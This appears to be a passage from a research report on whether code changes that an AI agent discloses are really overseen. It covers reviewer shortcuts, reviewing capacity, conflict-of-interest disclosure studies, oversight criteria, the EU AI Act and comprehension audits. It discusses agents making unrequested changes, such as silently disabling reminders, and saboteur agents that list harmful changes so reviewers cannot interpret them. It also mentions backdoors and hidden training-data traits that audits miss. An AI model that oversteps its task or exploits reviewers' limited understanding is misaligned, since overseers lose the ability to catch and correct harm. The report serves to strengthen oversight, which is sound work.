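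Relying on tests in place of a reviewer may be a good approach for a small program with a thorough set of tests, but the tests then have to cover every condition that matters. If an agent misunderstands the task, the tests it writes can contain the same misunderstanding, as can its specifications.

Other developers took the agent's plan as a reliable account of its work. One read the plan, objected to anything that looked wrong and didn't follow what the agent did afterwards. Another looked over the names and inputs of the new functions and asked the agent about any that seemed unnecessary. A third gave the same task to two agents and trusted their answers more if they agreed, although different models can make the same mistake.

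These shortcuts spare reviewers from reading the whole change, which takes a lot of work. An agent that corrects one fault may also alter other parts of the code, so a careful reviewer has to read everything again after each correction. One developer still read and approved every line, because colleagues would make decisions based on that developer's knowledge of how the code worked.

The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and covered older agents and mostly small tasks. All 17 developers used agents regularly, and 12 of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The study can show that experienced people take these shortcuts, but not how common the shortcuts are or how much harm gets through as a result.

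A reviewer can read every line of a change without being able to judge it. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit". The feature worked, but the developer admitted they weren't qualified to judge Go code. A project's records would still show that change as fully reviewed.

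## Whether a disclosed change counts as an overseen one

The developer who approved Go code without knowing Go could see the whole change, and so could the library's reviewer who approved the 0 that switched off the reminders. An organisation that counts such changes as overseen assumes that someone can examine a change the agent discloses, that whoever examines it will understand it, and that they will stop it if they understand that it is harmful.

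A disclosed change counts as overseen only if all three steps hold, so small weaknesses in each step compound. If each step independently holds for 90% of harmful changes, the three together stop about 73% of them (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

### Testing the three steps

Examining a change takes time that reviewers may not have. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states the condition for real review as

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

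where *V* is the number of items that need review in a given period, *L* is the time a proper review of each one takes, and *C* is the reviewers' total time. Suppose a team gets 40 changes a week, each needs 45 minutes, and the reviewers have 30 hours. They can just keep up. If agents double the number of changes, the reviewers must either leave half of them unread or give each one half the time it needs.

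Naito developed this condition for patent offices, courts and scientific journals, and calls it an uncalibrated hypothesis. Patent examination provides some evidence for it. When a promotion leaves examiners with fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. Hiring more reviewers may not help for long. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the reviewers' hours lets them keep up for only another 2.6 years.

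Understanding is the weakest of the three steps. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants had the code and the full requirements and could run tests, but they fixed only 39% of the silent defects. Reviewers couldn't understand a file of model weights by reading it, however much time they had.

Companies don't always expect the people who approve AI work to understand it, either. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, meaning that a person supervised the work, corrected its course and approved the output. Bodkin and colleagues point out that Anthropic's definition doesn't require the person to understand the work. They also quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

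A reviewer who understands that a change is harmful will usually reject it if they can. But the person who understands the change may not be the one with the power to reject it. In the myNetwork case, Demir understood the change, but only the maintainer could reject it.

### What disclosure is good for

Without disclosure, none of the three steps can begin. Disclosure also helps when nobody understands the change in advance. A complete record lets engineers find out later which change caused a problem and who or what made it, and restore the previous version. It also lets people outside the project look, which is how Demir found the malware.

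Disclosure is also some evidence that an agent didn't mean to hide anything, but it is weaker evidence if the agent couldn't have got away with leaving the change out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one agent in 100 is a saboteur and that honest agents list every change they make. If saboteurs list only 20% of their harmful changes, seeing a change in the manifest lowers the probability of sabotage from 1% to about 0.2%. If they list 90% because they know the version control system will show every edited line anyway, the probability falls only to about 0.9%.

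### What happened when advisers disclosed their interests

Researchers have studied disclosure for much longer in finance and medicine, where an adviser may earn more by giving bad advice. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, observe that policies on such conflicts of interest vary widely but almost always include disclosure, which is meant to make people more skeptical of the advice.

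Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this with jars of coins. Cain's doctoral dissertation, which has the same main title, gives the details. The 147 participants were students at Carnegie Mellon University. "Estimators" saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, then guessed what the coins were worth and earned money for accuracy. "Advisers" could examine the jar closely, and each wrote a suggested value for an estimator to read before guessing.

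The researchers paid some advisers when the estimator guessed accurately and others when the estimator guessed too high. Some estimators whose advisers gained from high guesses read a notice about this in large, bold type directly below the suggestion. The rest didn't know how their adviser earned money.

| How the adviser earned money | Average suggestion | Average estimate | Average error of estimates | Estimator's earnings per round |
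|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates, disclosed | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 | $1.64 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 | $1.59 |
| High estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 | $1.25 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers who gained from high guesses suggested $3.32 more than they privately believed when estimators didn't know about the conflict, and $7.10 more when they did. Cain suggests that advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discounting they expect from listeners, or may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, an effect called moral licensing.

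Estimators became more sceptical with disclosure, but not enough to offset the higher suggestions. The suggestions rose by $4, while the gap between suggestions and guesses grew by only about $2.50, an increase small enough to be chance. The average guess with disclosure, $18.14, was almost exactly the jars' true average of $18.16, but only because the guesses that were too high and too low cancelled out. Individual guesses were less accurate than without disclosure.

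One weakness of the experiment is that people tended to underestimate the jars, so inflated advice sometimes moved them closer to the truth. Cain therefore reports a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the prices of four houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers who gained from high estimates suggested an average of $236,137 without disclosure and $255,394 with it.

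Later experiments support the finding about advisers better than the finding about the people they advise. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, studied exaggeration and moral licensing further. Sah (2019) repeated the main study of that paper and again found that disclosure led to more biased advice, but found little or no evidence that the people receiving the advice made higher or less accurate estimates. However, Ismayilov and Potters (2013), in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, found that deceptive advice and mistrust were equally common with and without disclosure.

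Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that the experiments in which disclosure helps are often unrealistic, because they make it too obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain co-wrote the original study, so he isn't a neutral judge of the later ones. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy also used coin jars, but gave advisers a reputation to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

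Overall, the research suggests that disclosing a conflict of interest is an unreliable protection, rather than that it usually does harm.

### How far this applies to code

The advisers disclosed a motive, and the estimators couldn't open the jar and count the coins. A diff is more useful because it shows the change itself. A label saying that an AI wrote the code is a closer parallel to the advisers' disclosure, because reviewers who see it know to be careful but don't know what is wrong. The experiments give no reason to think that AI agents experience moral licensing. A person who submits an agent's work might experience it if they assume the reviewer will catch any problems.

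Here too, a warning probably helps little if people can't work out how to correct for it. Braz and colleagues told reviewers who had missed the unchecked number that the change contained a vulnerability, and most missed it again.

People may also trust someone more for making a disclosure. Taha and Petrocelli (2015), in *Disclosures About Disclosures*, suggest this as one reason people don't discount conflicted advice enough. In their experiment, people discounted the advice more when advisers also had to reveal that the law required the disclosure. A reviewer could likewise take a complete manifest as a sign that the agent is honest, even though the agent could not have submitted its work without one.

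*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018), an essay on making algorithms accountable, lists ten limitations of transparency. Three of them are that it can favour seeing a system over understanding it, that too much information can hide the part that matters, and that revealing a problem may change nothing if nobody has the power to act. A 2,000-line diff with one harmful line has the first two problems, even if the reviewer can reject it.

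### What effective oversight requires

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take reducing risk to be the main purpose of oversight. They conclude that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold:

- Causal power means that the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work is only a "pseudo-option".
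- Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what the risks are and which action would reduce them.
- Self-control means being able to decide on an action and carry it out. Someone whose job is so dull that their mind can't help wandering lacks it.
- Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other interests.

The library's reviewer had the power to reject the change, was alert and meant well, which met three of the four conditions for effective oversight. But the reviewer didn't know what the 0 would do, so the oversight was ineffective. The standard doesn't require perfect knowledge. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on what could go wrong. A reviewer may know enough to approve a change to a reminder's wording but not a change to a database's permissions.

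Sterz and colleagues also argue that a person is morally responsible for the outcome if and only if they meet the first three conditions. This excuses the library's reviewer, but taken literally it also excuses a reviewer who approved the change without opening it, who knew even less. It seems fairer to blame someone who skipped an easy check and excuse someone who couldn't have found the problem with the time and tools they had.

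An organisation that treats approval as oversight may blame both. Elish (2019), whom Bodkin and colleagues cite, calls a reviewer in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The reviewer takes the blame for a system they couldn't understand or control. This suits whoever built the system or set the deadlines, because the record shows that someone who could see every line approved the change.

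People may notice when their approval is a formality. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants with no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between their own actions and a drone crash.

### Whether disclosure makes reviewers less careful

An agent that asks for approval at every step discloses almost everything, but people may soon stop paying attention to what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". They also describe the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more an automatic system does, the less its operators practise the skills they need when it fails. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which programmers who learned a new library with AI help became worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding faults.

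Mitchell and colleagues also warn that training could reinforce poor oversight. If a developer trains an agent on people's approvals, a harmful change that a tired reviewer approved counts as a success.

Reviewers can be more careful when they know they must answer for a decision. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable checked more and relied less on automation. But Sterz and colleagues note that people who must file a report each time they overrule a system may let a bad decision stand when they can't explain their objection. A reviewer with a vague suspicion about one setting could approve it for the same reason.

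None of these studies compares reviewers who have a complete manifest with reviewers who don't, so the claim that full disclosure makes reviewers less careful is plausible but unproven. The volume and routine of reviewing may be the main reasons they become less careful, with or without a manifest.

### How the EU AI Act separates transparency from oversight

The European Union's AI Act has separate articles on transparency and human oversight for the AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 goes beyond disclosure by requiring providers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions.

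Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. In the text that Sterz and colleagues analysed, which Parliament had approved but the Council had not yet adopted, overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and to stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

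A provider that satisfies Article 13 still has to satisfy Article 14, so disclosure doesn't replace oversight under the Act. How much understanding is enough is less clear. Sterz and colleagues criticise the list in Article 14 for mixing very concrete demands, such as a stop button, with vague ones, and they expect courts to have to decide what "effective" means. They also point out that the list never mentions understanding a system's input.

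The Act covers the oversight of certain high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, rather than each change an agent makes to a program. It therefore doesn't determine whether most of the changes in this report count as overseen. An agent that edits a library's website would rarely fall under these articles, though an organisation could apply the same distinction to it.

### How serious an unrequested change is

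Agents sometimes make changes that nobody asked for. Someone then has to judge how serious such a change was, perhaps to decide whether the agent should keep its permissions or to score its behaviour in a test. That person may be tempted to be lenient if the agent listed the change in its manifest.

Suppose the librarian asks an agent to correct a spelling mistake in the reminder email. In one version, the agent also switches reminders off and lists "Turned reminders off" in its manifest. In the other, the agent instead raises the number of emails the program sends at once from 50 to 500, and lists that. But the library's mail company silently discards all email from any customer who sends more than 200 at once, a limit it has never published. The reviewer approves the change in both versions, and no borrower gets a reminder.

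Some leniency is reasonable when the agent states in the manifest that reminders are off, because this gives the reviewer a real chance to refuse. The entry about 500 emails gave no such chance. The agent may deserve leniency for that change too, but only because it had no way to know about the limit either. If it had found the limit in an old error log and still listed only the new number, it alone could have predicted the harm, and the manifest entry would have done little more than protect it from blame.

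| | The reviewer could predict the effect | The reviewer could not predict the effect |
|---|---|---|
| The agent had reason to expect harm | Serious, but the reviewer had a fair chance to stop it | Most serious, because listing the change protected nobody |
| The agent had no reason to expect harm | Usually minor | An accident, but the agent took a risk that nobody had asked it to take |

An agent that doesn't know what a setting will do has a good reason to leave it alone. Here, the library took on a risk in exchange for faster sending, which the librarian hadn't asked for. An agent that thinks an unrequested change is worthwhile can propose it separately and say what it couldn't check.

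If developers use these judgements in training, agents that get no leniency for listing a change might learn to stop listing changes. A hidden change should therefore always count as worse than the same change listed openly. But if every listed change got full leniency, an agent could do harm without penalty by choosing changes that reviewers can't interpret. Giving some leniency for listing a change, and more when the reviewer could use the entry, avoids both problems.

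Whoever judges this already knows what went wrong, which makes the effect seem easier to predict than it was. It would be fairer to show the change to several qualified people who don't know the outcome, give them the same time and tools the reviewer had, and ask them what it will do. If eight out of ten predict that reminders will stop, the reviewer had a fair chance of seeing it too, but if nobody does, the manifest entry is only weak evidence that the change was overseen.

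### Whether it can be undone in time

A mistaken approval matters less if the team can reverse the change. Version control makes it easy to restore an earlier version of a file, but someone first has to notice the harm. Suppose the library normally sends 200 reminders a day and nobody realises for three weeks that they have stopped. Restoring the setting takes a minute, but borrowers have already missed 4,200 reminders and may have paid fines. If the agent had instead sent borrowers' addresses to a stranger, the stranger would still have them after the file was restored.

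*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a team restores its files but a message the agent sent stays public. The paper examines 63 public papers, manuals and other documents about AI agents. Records of what an agent did were clearly visible in 37 of them, but ways to recover from a wrong action were clearly visible in only two, and ways for affected people to challenge such an action in only one. The documents were chosen for their technical detail rather than as a representative sample, and companies may have safeguards that their documents don't describe. Still, the people who build agents seem to write far more about recording actions than about repairing damage.

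Shi and DiFranzo argue that a log can be evidence when someone has to answer for an action, but that accountability also requires someone who can question the action and demand a correction. They recommend asking for approval just before important or hard-to-reverse steps instead of at every step, because frequent requests would encourage people to approve out of habit.

Changes can also become harder to reverse over time. After five months, other code may depend on the faulty line, so removing it could cause a new failure. The effects of bad training data are even harder to reverse. A team can delete the dataset in seconds, but a model trained on it keeps what it learned, and Bodkin and colleagues note that correcting this requires expensive retraining. Calling a change reversible therefore means little unless the team also knows how it would notice the harm and how soon.

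### Comprehension audits

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed the comprehension audit, a way to check whether the people responsible for AI-assisted work understand it. Independent experts question the team that directed the work and accepted the results. The researchers designed the audit for companies developing the most advanced AI, where a piece of work might be an experiment, a new dataset or a change to how a model is trained. One piece of work may include hundreds of commits and many pull requests.

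The auditors choose the work, study it and then call a meeting at short notice, so that the team doesn't have time to learn the material. The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. Team members have to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way, what it depends on and how it fails. They may use AI tools to find and display files, but not to analyse the work or produce answers.

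The team needs a deep understanding of the design, the software's behaviour and the process that led to it. It also needs to know the findings well, including how it analysed them. No single person has to know everything, but at least one member must be able to answer questions about each important aspect. The auditors look for evidence that the team had this understanding when it approved the work.

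They then grade the team as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. If the team fails, the company has to pause the release of anything that depends on the work until the team corrects the problem. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authority to release anything. Bodkin and colleagues say that individuals should face no discipline for failing, partly so that they have less reason to bluff.

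Auditors can check only a sample, so the formula for random tests of a hidden trigger also applies here. If 25% of all the work would fail an audit, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, a 90% chance requires 45 audits, and if 1% would fail, it requires 230. Random audits can therefore show that a company is losing its understanding of its own work, but they are much less likely to find a single harmful change that nobody understood.

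Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial with 22 audits would occupy two auditors full-time for about three months. The auditors would spend roughly 1,000 hours in total, or 45 per audit, and the company's staff would spend another 150. The estimate excludes the time the company would spend introducing the auditors to its work and giving them access. A leading AI company could easily afford two experts for three months, but a volunteer project or a library couldn't.

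Auditors may hesitate to fail a company that pays them or controls their access. Bodkin and colleagues suggest an independent review board and, ideally, a legal requirement that companies not choose their own auditors. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither promise includes testing whether staff understand their work.

Another objection is that AI reviewers might catch more harmful changes than people who understand the code. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown AI review to be adequate on its own. This is a fair argument for keeping people involved, but it doesn't show that an hour spent preparing for an audit prevents more harm than an hour spent on better tests.

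The audits are also weakest for the changes that are hardest to understand. They don't require anyone to explain what causes a model's behaviour, since no expert reliably can. A team could therefore train a model on number sequences that carry a hidden trait and still pass, provided it could explain where the data came from and why it used them. The audits also test what people know about a change but not whether their intentions are appropriate, so a human saboteur who planted a backdoor could easily answer the questions, knowing exactly how it works.

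Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit on a real team. Bodkin and colleagues want two auditors who grade separately to agree at least 90% of the time, which would show that the grades are consistent but not that they are right. They acknowledge that if a trial found few gaps, either the staff understood their work or the audit missed the gaps. A trial could help to distinguish these by including a few volunteers who present an agent's work without having read it, since a sound audit should fail them.
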